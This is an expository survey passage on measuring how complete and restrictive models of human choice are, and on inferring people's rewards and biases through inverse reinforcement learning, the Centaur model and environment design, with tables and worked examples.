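The first data set contains 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. The students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts they will name each lottery's average payout. Under cumulative prospect theory, people can distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently.

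| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

An error of 67 is only slightly worse than the lookup table's. Most of the remaining error arises because students gave different answers to the same lottery, which no formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict.

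More information about each student can reduce the prediction error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, then predicted each group's answers to the other 45. The lookup table's error fell to 55.45, because some of what had looked like noise was stable differences between students.

Theories of how people make up coin flips did much worse. Volunteers produced 21,975 strings of eight made-up flips, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives an error of 0.25. The better of two psychological theories had an error of 0.2492 and the lookup table had 0.2441, so the theory was 14% complete. A cruder table that used only the number of heads so far was 59% complete, which means the theories left out something fairly simple.

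Completeness also depends on the tasks the experimenter chooses. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model of how people play an unfamiliar game assumes that some players choose at random and others respond to players less sophisticated than themselves. It was 68% complete on games in which no action was always worse than another, but 97% complete on games in which one action was clearly the best reply to a random opponent. An experimenter could therefore make a theory look nearly perfect by choosing games that suit it.

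### Why a good fit can mean little

We learn little from a model's fit to the real data if it would have fitted any data. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure a model's flexibility by fitting it to randomly generated data sets that satisfy only mild conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. For each data set, they divide the fitted model's error by the error of the naive rule, after subtracting any unavoidable error from both. The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model fits all the artificial data perfectly and 1 if it never improves on the naive rule. For the real data, the same ratio is 1 minus the model's completeness.

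A good model fits what people do and little else, so it scores high on both measures. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang generated 100 data sets for the 25 lotteries with gains, and another 100 for 466 simple games.

| Model | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Lotteries: distorted probabilities only | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Lotteries: curved value of money only | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
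| Games: cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Games: noisy reply to a random opponent | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Games: hierarchy with noisy replies | 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Prospect theory removed 95% of the avoidable error on the real answers, but it also removed an average of 71% on the artificial ones. A good part of its success therefore comes from flexibility, even though it has only three parameters. Dropping the parameter for the curved value of money costs four percentage points of completeness and makes the model much more restrictive. (The formulas in both papers predict a utility without converting it back into money, so the scores apply to that version of the theories.)

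One model assumes that people reply noisily to an opponent who plays at random, following the Boltzmann formula with one inverse temperature. It predicts first-time play much better than the cognitive hierarchy does and is slightly more restrictive. Adding the hierarchy to this model makes it more flexible but hardly improves its predictions. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang suspect that the hierarchy would do better with players who had learned from experience.

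Restrictiveness depends on how the analyst generates the artificial data. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang varied their method slightly, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They consider their finding robust because the theory remained flexible throughout. But the range is wide enough that a small difference between two separately measured scores isn't a good reason to choose one model over another.

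Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting, but it doesn't replace this measure, because it tends to favour increasingly flexible models as the sample grows. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that machine-learning models generally achieve high completeness because they are flexible, and suggests looking for models that no rival beats on both measures. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) goes further and penalises a theory if many of its parameter settings predict badly, even when the best one predicts well.

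Researchers can still use a neural network to find the lowest achievable error. That task only requires the network to predict well, and its flexibility helps.

### Complete models with the wrong preferences

The example of the person who chose among X, Y and Z shows that these scores are a poor guide to preferences. The models with one and with two inverse temperatures are both 100% complete, and both have a restrictiveness of about 0 because either could have matched almost any other pair of choice rates. Yet the model with one temperature ranks X and Y wrongly, and the model with two can't rank them. A neural network trained on the same choices couldn't help, because both models already capture everything predictable in those choices.

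Fudenberg, Gao and Liang say that their measures don't distinguish a model with one best-fitting parameter value from a model with many. Better prediction therefore doesn't identify preferences, however flexible the model is.

A low completeness score is more informative, because it proves that the simple model is missing a regular pattern. But the pattern may have nothing to do with what people want. Suppose shoppers tend to pick whichever product is on the left. A model that ignores this habit predicts worse than it could, but it can still rank the products correctly if the analyst places them at random.

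### Telling a wrong model from a noisy person

A simple model may predict some people much worse than others, either because they decide in a way the model doesn't capture or because their choices are noisy. Ger and colleagues try to distinguish these causes in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice-behavior*. A recurrent neural network uses information from earlier choices, so it can learn many kinds of habit and strategy. If the simple model predicts someone badly and the network predicts her well, the simple model is probably wrong for her. If the network does no better, her choices are probably noisy.

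They first tested this on 300 artificial players of a two-step game. The player picks one of two options, which leads to one second stage 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, then picks again for a possible reward. One hundred players combined planning with trial-and-error learning, 100 repeated their earlier actions out of habit, and 100 chose at random with an alternating bias towards one hand. Each player completed three blocks of 200 trials.

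Ger and colleagues then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of these three models and had to decide which players followed it, by checking whether the network predicted each player better than the model did. The laboratory was right about 86% of the time, compared with about 70% when it used logistic regression instead of the network. But the test was rather easy, because the network had already trained on 200 other players of all three kinds, including the two that the laboratory was not supposed to know about.

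Their second measure is how long the network benefits from training. Researchers usually stop training when predictions for a separate set of choices stop improving, because after that the network is learning chance patterns in the sample. This point should come earlier when the data are noisier. Among the artificial players, the correlation between noise and the best number of training rounds was between −0.62 and −0.74, depending on the kind of player.

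Ger and colleagues applied both measures to 54 people aged 14 to 24, who played the game in three sessions of 121, 121 and 201 trials. They first trained the network on data from 515 other people. The standard model, which combines planning with trial and error, predicted people with higher IQ scores somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28). The network predicted better than the standard model on average, but its advantage didn't vary detectably with IQ. Its predictions also kept improving for longer when it trained on the higher-scoring half, for an average of 333 rounds against 227 for the lower-scoring half. They provisionally concluded that people with lower scores chose more noisily and were no more likely than others to use a strategy that the standard model misses.

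The journal *eLife* published two reviewers' objections alongside the paper. One pointed out that the method assumes the network predicts as well as any model could, although even in the simulations it sometimes predicted worse than the true model. Someone who follows a precise rule that the network can't learn would look noisy. The network could easily fail to learn a rule that depends on events many trials earlier. The number of training rounds might also depend on something other than noise, such as how fast a person learns.

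The other reviewer doubted that the method adds much to existing practice. Analysts can already simulate choices from a fitted model and compare them with the real ones, which often reveals a problem and suggests how to fix it. The three kinds of artificial player were so different that almost any method would have separated them. The human result depends on finding no difference between groups. Few laboratories have another 500 participants for training.

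Ger and colleagues reply that the network did improve predictions for the human players, so it captured something that the standard model lacks, though they didn't identify what. They accept that a network can't replace careful modelling, but argue that it can help a researcher decide whether to keep looking for a better model. That seems reasonable when the network has a large advantage, but a researcher who finds no advantage shouldn't conclude that there is no better model to find.

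### From one task to 160

Psychologists have also used flexible predictors to improve their theories. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices between gambles for nearly 10,000 problems, and trained neural networks on them under constraints taken from existing theories. This led them to a model that was more accurate than those theories and that people could still interpret. Their result is compatible with the finding that prospect theory was 95% complete, since that figure came from only 50 lotteries with two outcomes each.

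Binz and colleagues extended the approach from one task to many. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that they trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. According to the critique *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The participants in this comparison were new, but the experiments were part of the training data. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data.

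Centaur's predictions can serve as a target for simpler models. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how Binz and colleagues repeatedly refined an interpretable model of one task until it predicted nearly as well as Centaur. The refined model changed their conclusion about the task. The original candidates had suggested that people weigh and add together all the information, but the refined model suggested that they combine rules of thumb. The researchers only needed Centaur to show that better predictions were possible, so its inner workings didn't matter.

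Most of Centaur's critics object to the larger claim that it is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. The paper also argues that Centaur isn't restrictive, in this section's terms, because it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

A result from an experiment with economic games seems to point the other way. Participants predicted the choices of either other people or an artificial agent with matching statistics. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted people well (64% correct) and the artificial agent badly (35%). Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure comes from this one. The result shows that the trained Centaur has some specifically human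 tendencies, but it doesn't show what the same network would have learned from other data, which is the critics' question.

Other critics question whether similar answers imply similar thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same responses, so matching people's responses isn't enough to show that a model thinks as they do. Centaur's responses don't always match, either. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes critics' findings that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a fundamental weakness in understanding instructions. If Centaur relies on patterns in past answers instead of on the instructions, its predictions may fail when an experimenter changes them,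 which would matter even to someone who only wanted a forecast.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs one task, not 160, because in every experiment it is given a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself. The paper accepts that such models may become increasingly accurate at predicting behaviour that researchers can put into words. Predictive accuracy is enough for an analyst who wants to know how much a simple model misses.

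She does need the predictor to be close to the best possible, and Centaur sometimes isn't. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares it with much smaller language models on experiments that none of the models were trained on. The measure is log loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people chose. On one version of the two-step game, where guessing scores 1.39, Centaur scored 0.46 with 70 billion parameters, and a model with 4 billion scored 0.24.

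If a simple model of this game also scored 0.46, it would look 100% complete when measured against Centaur, but 81% complete when measured against the smaller network. An analyst who used only Centaur might stop looking for improvements. On a loss-aversion task, the two networks scored almost the same, with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.52 for the smaller one. The analyst should try several flexible predictors, because neither size nor fame shows which will come closest to the limit on a given task.

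### Three robots that share a road with a driver

The comparisons so far have measured how well models predict people's choices. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) instead compared approaches by how well a robot acted in a simulation of human-robot interaction on a three-lane road.

The robot's car starts in the middle lane with a human driver behind it, in either the middle or the left lane. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, so the robot has to move left. It does best by merging in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. A robot whose model leaves out its influence on the human will wait for the human to pass and lose time.

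The "human" was a program that planned five steps ahead. It wanted to move forward, avoid the other car, keep to the middle of its lane, stay on the road and drive smoothly. It also knew what the robot was planning to do, which is a strong assumption. Swamy and colleagues compared three approaches:

- A goal-based model assumes that the human pursues these aims and uses IRL to learn how much each one matters. The robot then plans its own route, taking the human's likely response into account.
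- A black-box model is a neural network that predicts the human's actions from recent movements and the robot's plan. It assumes nothing about goals. The robot plans with these predictions in the same way.
- Model-free learning doesn't predict the human at all. The robot learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward.

Swamy and colleagues first trained both the goal-based and black-box models on the human driving alone. They then trained both on varying amounts of interaction data, five times for each amount. They ran model-free learning only four times because it needed so much more data.

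| Approach | Interaction data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | The human near a car moving at constant speed | Merges in front from the start, and improves with data |
| Black-box | The same | Lets the human pass, and doesn't improve |
| Black-box | The robot's own drives, collected as it learns | Doesn't improve |
| Black-box | Its own drives and those of an ideal robot | Catches up, with roughly ten times as much data |
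| Model-free | Its own trial and error | Never catches up, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The black-box robot's data had no examples of humans making room for a merging car, so it predicted that none would and never tried to merge. Its own drives therefore added no such examples. Data from an ideal robot fixed this, but a real designer wouldn't have an ideal robot.

The goal-based robot didn't need such examples. Its model already included people's tendency to avoid collisions, so it could predict that a human would slow down for a merging car. Swamy and colleagues point out that this robot might have got stuck too if the early data had given collision avoidance no weight. Model-free learning was also at a disadvantage because the other robots started with a model of how the cars would move, which the model-free robot had to learn.

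### Drivers who break the assumptions

Until then, the goal-based model had been exactly right about the human, apart from the weights it had to learn. Swamy and colleagues next made it wrong in eight ways by changing how the human drove. Three of the changes affected planning. One driver had blind spots, another swerved out of the lane at the slightest sign that the robot was moving into it, and a third planned only one step ahead. A fourth minded cars in front or behind more than cars alongside, a fifth could accelerate and turn only half as hard, and a sixth disliked having anyone in their blind spot. The seventh drove slowly and stopped in panic when a car came close behind, and the eighth was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot.

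Swamy and colleagues left out model-free learning this time and gave the black-box model data from near-ideal driving. The goal-based robot still did better at first with every driver. With enough data, the black-box robot matched its performance in most cases but never exceeded it, even though the goal-based model's predictions were still wrong.

Some of those wrong predictions helped the robot. The goal-based model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than the driver really did, so the robot merged in front. Both robots planned only a few steps ahead, and merging was worse than waiting over those steps but better over the whole drive. Suppose that merging, compared with waiting, loses the robot 1 point over the next few steps but gains it 4 points later. A robot that predicts accurately but plans only those few steps misses the later gain, so it waits. One that wrongly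 predicts that the driver will brake may calculate a small gain, merge, and finish 3 points ahead.

A better prediction can therefore produce a worse plan if the old error was offsetting a flaw in the planner. Swamy and colleagues warn that a wrong model could just as easily make a short-sighted planner worse. They expect black-box models would usually overtake the goal-based model with enough of the right data. Improving the planner would be better than keeping the error, since the two mistakes might not cancel out on another road.

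Finally, they tested the models trained on the original driver with the altered drivers, without further training. The goal-based model generally transferred better. The short-sighted, panicking and less capable drivers were slower than the original, so the merge worked even better than before. The black-box model's predictions got worse because these drivers behaved unlike anything in its data. The goal-based model also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. Both models did about as well as before with the driver who swerved early and the one who guarded the blind spot, because these two behaved much like the original.

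These results favour the simpler model when data are scarce or conditions are about to change, but they come from one task and simulated drivers. Swamy and colleagues first tried a task in which the robot had to get a driver in front to move aside. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan in that task, so they designed the merging task to make the human's response matter more. They also scored each robot on its own driving, so a model could get the top score even if its account of what the driver wanted was wrong.

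## Make a richer model learnable with new data or assumptions

In the X, Y and Z example, the analyst who gave the person a separate inverse temperature for each setting had a model that contained the truth, but she couldn't use it to rank the two options. To rank them, she needs information that isn't in her existing data. She can collect it by observing other kinds of choices, or she can assume it.

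### Calibrating with a known gap

Suppose the analyst adds a choice in each setting between two options whose utilities she knows differ by 1. The person's log-odds of choosing the better option then equal the inverse temperature, which is 2 in the familiar setting and 0.5 in the unfamiliar one. Dividing the original log-odds by these values gives utility gaps of 1.2/2 = 0.6 for X over Z and 0.5/0.5 = 1.0 for Y over Z, so the person prefers Y to X. To rank X and Y, the analyst doesn't need to know the utility difference between the added options, as long as it is the same in both settings. A difference of 3 would give log-odds of 6 and 1.5. Their ratio would still be 4, and the person prefers Y whenever this ratio is above 2.4.

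But the correction is noisy. With 50 calibration choices in the unfamiliar setting, the estimated log-odds of 0.5 have a standard error of about 0.29. An estimate one standard error too low would put Y's gap at 2.4, and one standard error too high would put it at 0.63. Even if the analyst knew the original choice rates exactly, she would still rank X above Y about one time in six with 50 calibration choices in each setting. She would need about 210 in each setting for the evidence in favour of Y to reach two standard errors.

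If she can offer X and Y together, she should do that instead of calibrating, which is for cases where the two options never appear together. In the familiar setting, the log-odds for Y over X would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and 50 choices would estimate them with a standard error of about 0.31.

It also relies on the person being as reliable in the calibration choices as in the choices that matter. Suppose the analyst calibrates with sums of money, and the person takes more care over money. In the unfamiliar setting, the person's inverse temperature is 1 for money but 0.5 for Y and Z. The analyst would divide 0.5 by 1, conclude that Y is worth only 0.5 more than Z, and rank X above Y again. The analyst's model would fit every choice rate perfectly, so she could not detect the error from the data.

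### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Calibration is harder when the analyst doesn't know what form a person's biases take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes only random error can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. One who wrongly attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing.

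They tried to learn the whole planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000. In the other, they had no known rewards, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

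The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal and five had systematic biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would succeed. Each of the six also had a version that made Boltzmann errors. Each score is the reward an optimal planner would collect by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

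| Model of the demonstrator | Six without random errors | Six with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact optimal planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner gave the best average, but its advantage over assuming optimality came entirely from demonstrators who made random errors. For the others, a network that assumed optimality did just as well as one that learned their biases, and an exact optimal planner did better than either. Shah and colleagues suggest that mistakes mattered little in this task, because an analyst who finds the best square can ignore most of the other rewards. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance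 more than learning the biases helped. That is true for the demonstrators without random errors, but testing it for the noisy ones would require an exact planner that allows for noise, which the comparison lacks.

### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues use the same kind of data to train a network that predicts the reward from behaviour, without learning a planner. On the 2019 grids, it came close to the maximum and matched or beat the earlier method with all twelve demonstrators. This suggests that the planner network was the weak point in 2019, and that known rewards were more useful than they had seemed.

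The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. The network received 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 positions labelled with their rewards. In one test the arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

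The network also worked with a demonstrator who always reached for the mirror image of the goal. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the goal or the planner is reversed, but we can tell from the training tasks, as long as the demonstrator keeps making the same mistake.

The method needs many labels for difficult tasks. In the next table, the demonstrator circled a point some way from the goal.

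| Training tasks | Labelled positions per task | Score, reaching | Score, picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True rewards | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

When the labelled positions left out regions the arm could reach, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the arm learned to move into those regions.

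Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the predicted reward converges to the average reward among training tasks that produce the same behaviour. This is the best possible answer on average, but the ambiguity remains. The impatient person who values a distant goal at 1 and the lukewarm person who values it at 0.6 make the same choices. If the training data contained nine impatient people for every lukewarm one, the network would predict 0.96 for both. This is far too high for the lukewarm person, and the prediction would change if the analyst recruited a different mix of people.

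The guarantee also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. An experimenter can assign people a goal, such as moving a block to a target, but people may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own. They may also want something the experimenter didn't assign, such as finishing early. A network would then learn to treat haste as a bias, and would ignore it in someone who was short of time.

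### Watching the same person in several environments

If known rewards aren't available, the analyst can instead watch a person pursue the same unknown rewards under different conditions. Under causal entropy maximisation with a known weight α on entropy, one policy fixes the reward function except for the value *V*(*s*) of each state. A second environment produces a second policy, and the same reward function must explain both. So for every state and action,

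α log π₁(*a* | *s*) + *V*₁(*s*) − γE₁[*V*₁(*s*′)] = α log π₂(*a* | *s*) + *V*₂(*s*) − γE₂[*V*₂(*s*′)],

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if the environments differ enough, the solution is unique up to a constant. The constant always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices. If the environments are too similar, many of the equations repeat each other and more ambiguity remains.

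Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for one environment and two discount factors. An analyst can't easily change how patient someone is, but she can get much the same effect by adding a risk of interruption. In the café example, a 10% chance at each step that the outing ends would lower the person's effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. The hidden bonus for entering and penalty for leaving would then add up to 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 instead of cancelling, so someone who has them would visit the café more often than someone who doesn't.

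The same trick separates the impatient person from the lukewarm one, even though their discount factors are unknown and the theorem doesn't apply. If the goal has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, pursuing it from two steps away is worth 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.52 to the impatient person, who still prefers it to the distractor worth 0.5. It is worth only 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.44 to the lukewarm person, who takes the distractor. An analyst who sees someone make the original choices and then pursue the goal in this case can rule out any value for the goal below about 0.76.

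### Choosing which environments to use

Most new environments would not have helped. For example, at five steps from the goal, both people take the distractor with or without the added risk. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) describes the same problem in physiotherapy apps, where a patient who discounts steeply and a patient who cares little about recovery may both avoid the exercises. Several environments can help tell them apart, but finding the right ones is a difficult search problem.

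An analyst who can design any environment she likes needs only a few to learn a reward function. The algorithm in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) learns a reward function over *d* states to within an error of ε, using a number of environments proportional to log(*d*/ε). With ε at 0.01, going from 100 states to 10,000 raises that number by only 50%. If the analyst has to choose from a limited set, the paper recommends repeatedly picking the environment that most reduces the range of possible reward functions.

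Later methods differ in how they judge an environment before anyone has acted in it. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for environments where a policy based on current beliefs about the reward could do badly. *AMBER* (2024), a workshop paper by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, generates environments where the person's behaviour is hard to predict from those beliefs. If two plausible reward functions lead to different actions, seeing which action the person takes will rule one out. But an action can also be hard to predict because the person is nearly indifferent between the options, so unpredictability is a good guide only if the person makes few random errors.

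In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how much the person's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward function changed slightly. They then choose the environment that reveals most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. Their guarantee holds only if the learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. In simulations with ten available environments and 100 demonstrations, they test the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

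| How the learner picked environments | Available environments all very different | Available environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each in turn, then the most informative | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The most informative from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

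When the environments were all very different, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one. Choosing carefully mattered when some environments were nearly redundant. In another experiment with 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100.

More demonstrations can't reveal parts of the reward function that don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. Villin and colleagues prove only that, if those parts matter in a new environment, the loss falls to a level set by the missing information, so the analyst has to widen the set of environments.

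The selected mazes were often unsolvable. A simulated person who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. A real person might look for a hidden exit, get annoyed or give up.

### When biases change with the environment

The guarantees for multiple environments assume that the analyst knows how the person plans and that the person plans the same way in all of them. Villin and colleagues show that an expert who departs from their model adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. Shah and colleagues needed a weaker assumption, that people plan the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They still call this assumption very strong, because people often have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

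Adding a risk of interruption to remove the ambiguity can bring a new bias into play. Suppose the impatient person treats the 10% chance of losing the goal as a 20% chance. At two steps from the goal, pursuing it now seems worth 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, so this person takes the distractor. They make the same choices as the lukewarm person at every distance. An analyst who assumed this person judged the risk accurately would conclude that the goal was worth less than 0.94 to them, when it is worth 1. This bias had no effect in the original environment, which involved no risk.

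A new environment can still help if it adds more information than unknowns. In the X, Y and Z example, each setting had its own inverse temperature and only one choice rate. Suppose the analyst finds a third setting in which she can offer X against Z and also Y against Z. This adds one inverse temperature but two choice rates. Whatever the new inverse temperature is, the log-odds for Y over Z will be 1.0/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times those for X over Z, so she can see that Y is better. She only has to assume that the person is equally reliable in these two choices.

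### Perturbing behaviour on purpose

Engineers often identify an unknown system by varying its inputs and recording how it responds. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes studying people this way, ideally in virtual reality, where a researcher can control and repeat the conditions exactly. In one example, the rules of a task change without warning while the researcher records the participant's choices and reaction times. The researcher fits a model to these responses, then gives both the participant and the model a new sequence of rule changes. The model passes if its responses are statistically indistinguishable from the participant's.

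This is a more demanding test than prediction under familiar conditions, and it gives the analyst a way to say how wrong a whole family of models is. For each model in the family, take the perturbation on which it does worst and measure the distance between its behaviour and the person's. The smallest of these worst-case distances is the family's intrinsic reconstruction error,

ε\* = min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>*u*</sub> *D*(person under *u*, model θ under *u*),

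where *u* is a perturbation and *D* measures the distance between two distributions of behaviour. No amount of fitting can bring the family's worst-case error below ε\*.

Suppose we measure distance by the difference in choice rates. For the original choices among X, Y and Z, the family with one inverse temperature has an ε\* of zero because it reproduces both choice rates exactly. In the added calibration choices, the person picks the better option 88% of the time in the familiar setting and 62% in the unfamiliar one. A model with one inverse temperature has to predict the same rate for both settings. Its closest prediction is about 75%, so ε\* rises to 13 percentage points and the analyst can see that the family is wrong. The family with two inverse temperatures still has an ε\* of zero.

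By Cipresso's definition, removing perturbations can only lower the worst-case error, so a large ε\* can't mean that the perturbations weren't informative enough, although he suggests it could. Uninformative perturbations may instead keep the analyst from finding the best model in the family. His simulation of a simple linear system illustrates this. When the inputs varied a lot, the fitted model's responses to new inputs were at a distance of 0.35 from the true system's. When the inputs were nearly constant, the distance was 1.62.

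He also proposes a measure of how well a set of perturbations separates the models in a family. It is the separation that the best perturbation achieves between the two models that are hardest to tell apart. As defined, it is zero for almost any family with a continuous parameter, since two nearly equal parameter values predict nearly the same behaviour. An analyst could fix this by comparing only models that differ enough to change her decision.

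The main drawback is that each person has to go through many trials. Cipresso acknowledges that reconstructing one individual's behaviour requires some stability from trial to trial, but people learn, get tired and guess what an experiment is about. The most revealing perturbations, such as severe stress, may also be unethical. The proposal has so far been tried only in simulation. Even a model that passed every test might wrongly divide behaviour into goals and mistakes, since any reward function can explain any policy if the planner is free to vary.

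### Borrowing from other studies and other people

An analyst who can't run new experiments may know something about common biases. Suppose earlier studies suggest that people in this situation have discount factors between 0.75 and 0.85. Combined with the original choices between the goal and the distractor, this range puts the value of the goal between 0.81 and 1.58. The case for such a prior is that ignoring the studies would mean assuming that every discount factor is equally plausible, which nobody believes. But the analyst can't use the original choices to test the prior, because every discount factor below 1 fits them. If the person is the lukewarm one, she will overestimate the value of the goal however many choices of this kind she records.

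If an observer knows a person's bias, that person's rewards can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from the move. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows the observer which reward is larger. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, because a cautious person who values the reward enormously could make the same risky move.

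Pooling data across people helps when each person's record is short. The 50 calibration choices described earlier gave an estimated inverse temperature of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.29. If other people's inverse temperatures in the unfamiliar setting average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of about 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.16. But pooling biases the estimates for unusual people toward the average. Someone with a true inverse temperature of 0.2 would receive an estimate of about 0.47 on average, and the analyst would think that person's preferences were less than half as strong as they are.

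The analyst can check part of this assumption by looking at how much choice rates vary between people, but she can't check whether people who make the same choices, like the impatient and lukewarm people, have the same biases. Pooling can remove this ambiguity only if some people faced more revealing choices and what the analyst learns from them also holds for the rest. Cipresso also warns that a model of the population may describe no individual in it. If half of a group always picks X and the other half always picks Z, the pooled data look like those of one person choosing at random.

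### Deciding what counts as a mistake

All these methods rely on a judgement about what people want or how sensibly they pursue it. Training on known rewards relies on someone's judgement of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Without known rewards, an analyst may assume, as Shah and colleagues did, that people are close to optimal.

Even that weak assumption made a large difference. The inferred rewards scored 86% on average when the network started as an optimal planner, but only 3% when this step was left out and everything else was trained in the same way. Yet the second network predicted more of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards (72%, compared with 64% for the first). Choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have meant picking the one that inferred rewards far less well.

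The assumption works because it rules out planners that pursue the opposite of what a person wants. It does much less to settle milder disagreements, such as whether steep discounting is a mistake. Suppose the analyst knows the impatient person's rewards and discount factor exactly, and the goal is again ten steps away, so its discounted value is 0.11. Steering this person from the distractor worth 0.5 to the goal leaves them better off by 0.5 if the discounting is a mistake, but worse off by 0.39 (0.5 − 0.11) if it is part of what they want.

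Both views predict the same choices in every environment, so no experiment on choices can decide between them. Even if the person says on reflection that the goal was worth waiting for, the analyst still has to decide that this answer counts for more than the choice. If she writes that decision down as an assumption, the person and others can at least dispute it, which they can't easily do if it is hidden in the starting weights of a network.

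## Act when several explanations remain

An analyst may have to make a decision even when she has no more experiments to run and no further assumptions she is willing to defend. Suppose she must buy a present for the person who chose among X, Y and Z, and she can't observe any more choices first. Two explanations of those choices remain. If the recipient is equally reliable in both settings, X is worth 1.2 more than Z to the recipient, and Y is worth 0.5 more. If the recipient is four times as reliable in the familiar setting, X is worth 0.6 more than Z, and Y is worth 1.0 more. The analyst could also buy a gift card, which is worth 0.7 more than Z under either explanation.

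| Present | Payoff if equally reliable | Payoff if four times as reliable | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff, with 80% on the second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Gift card | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

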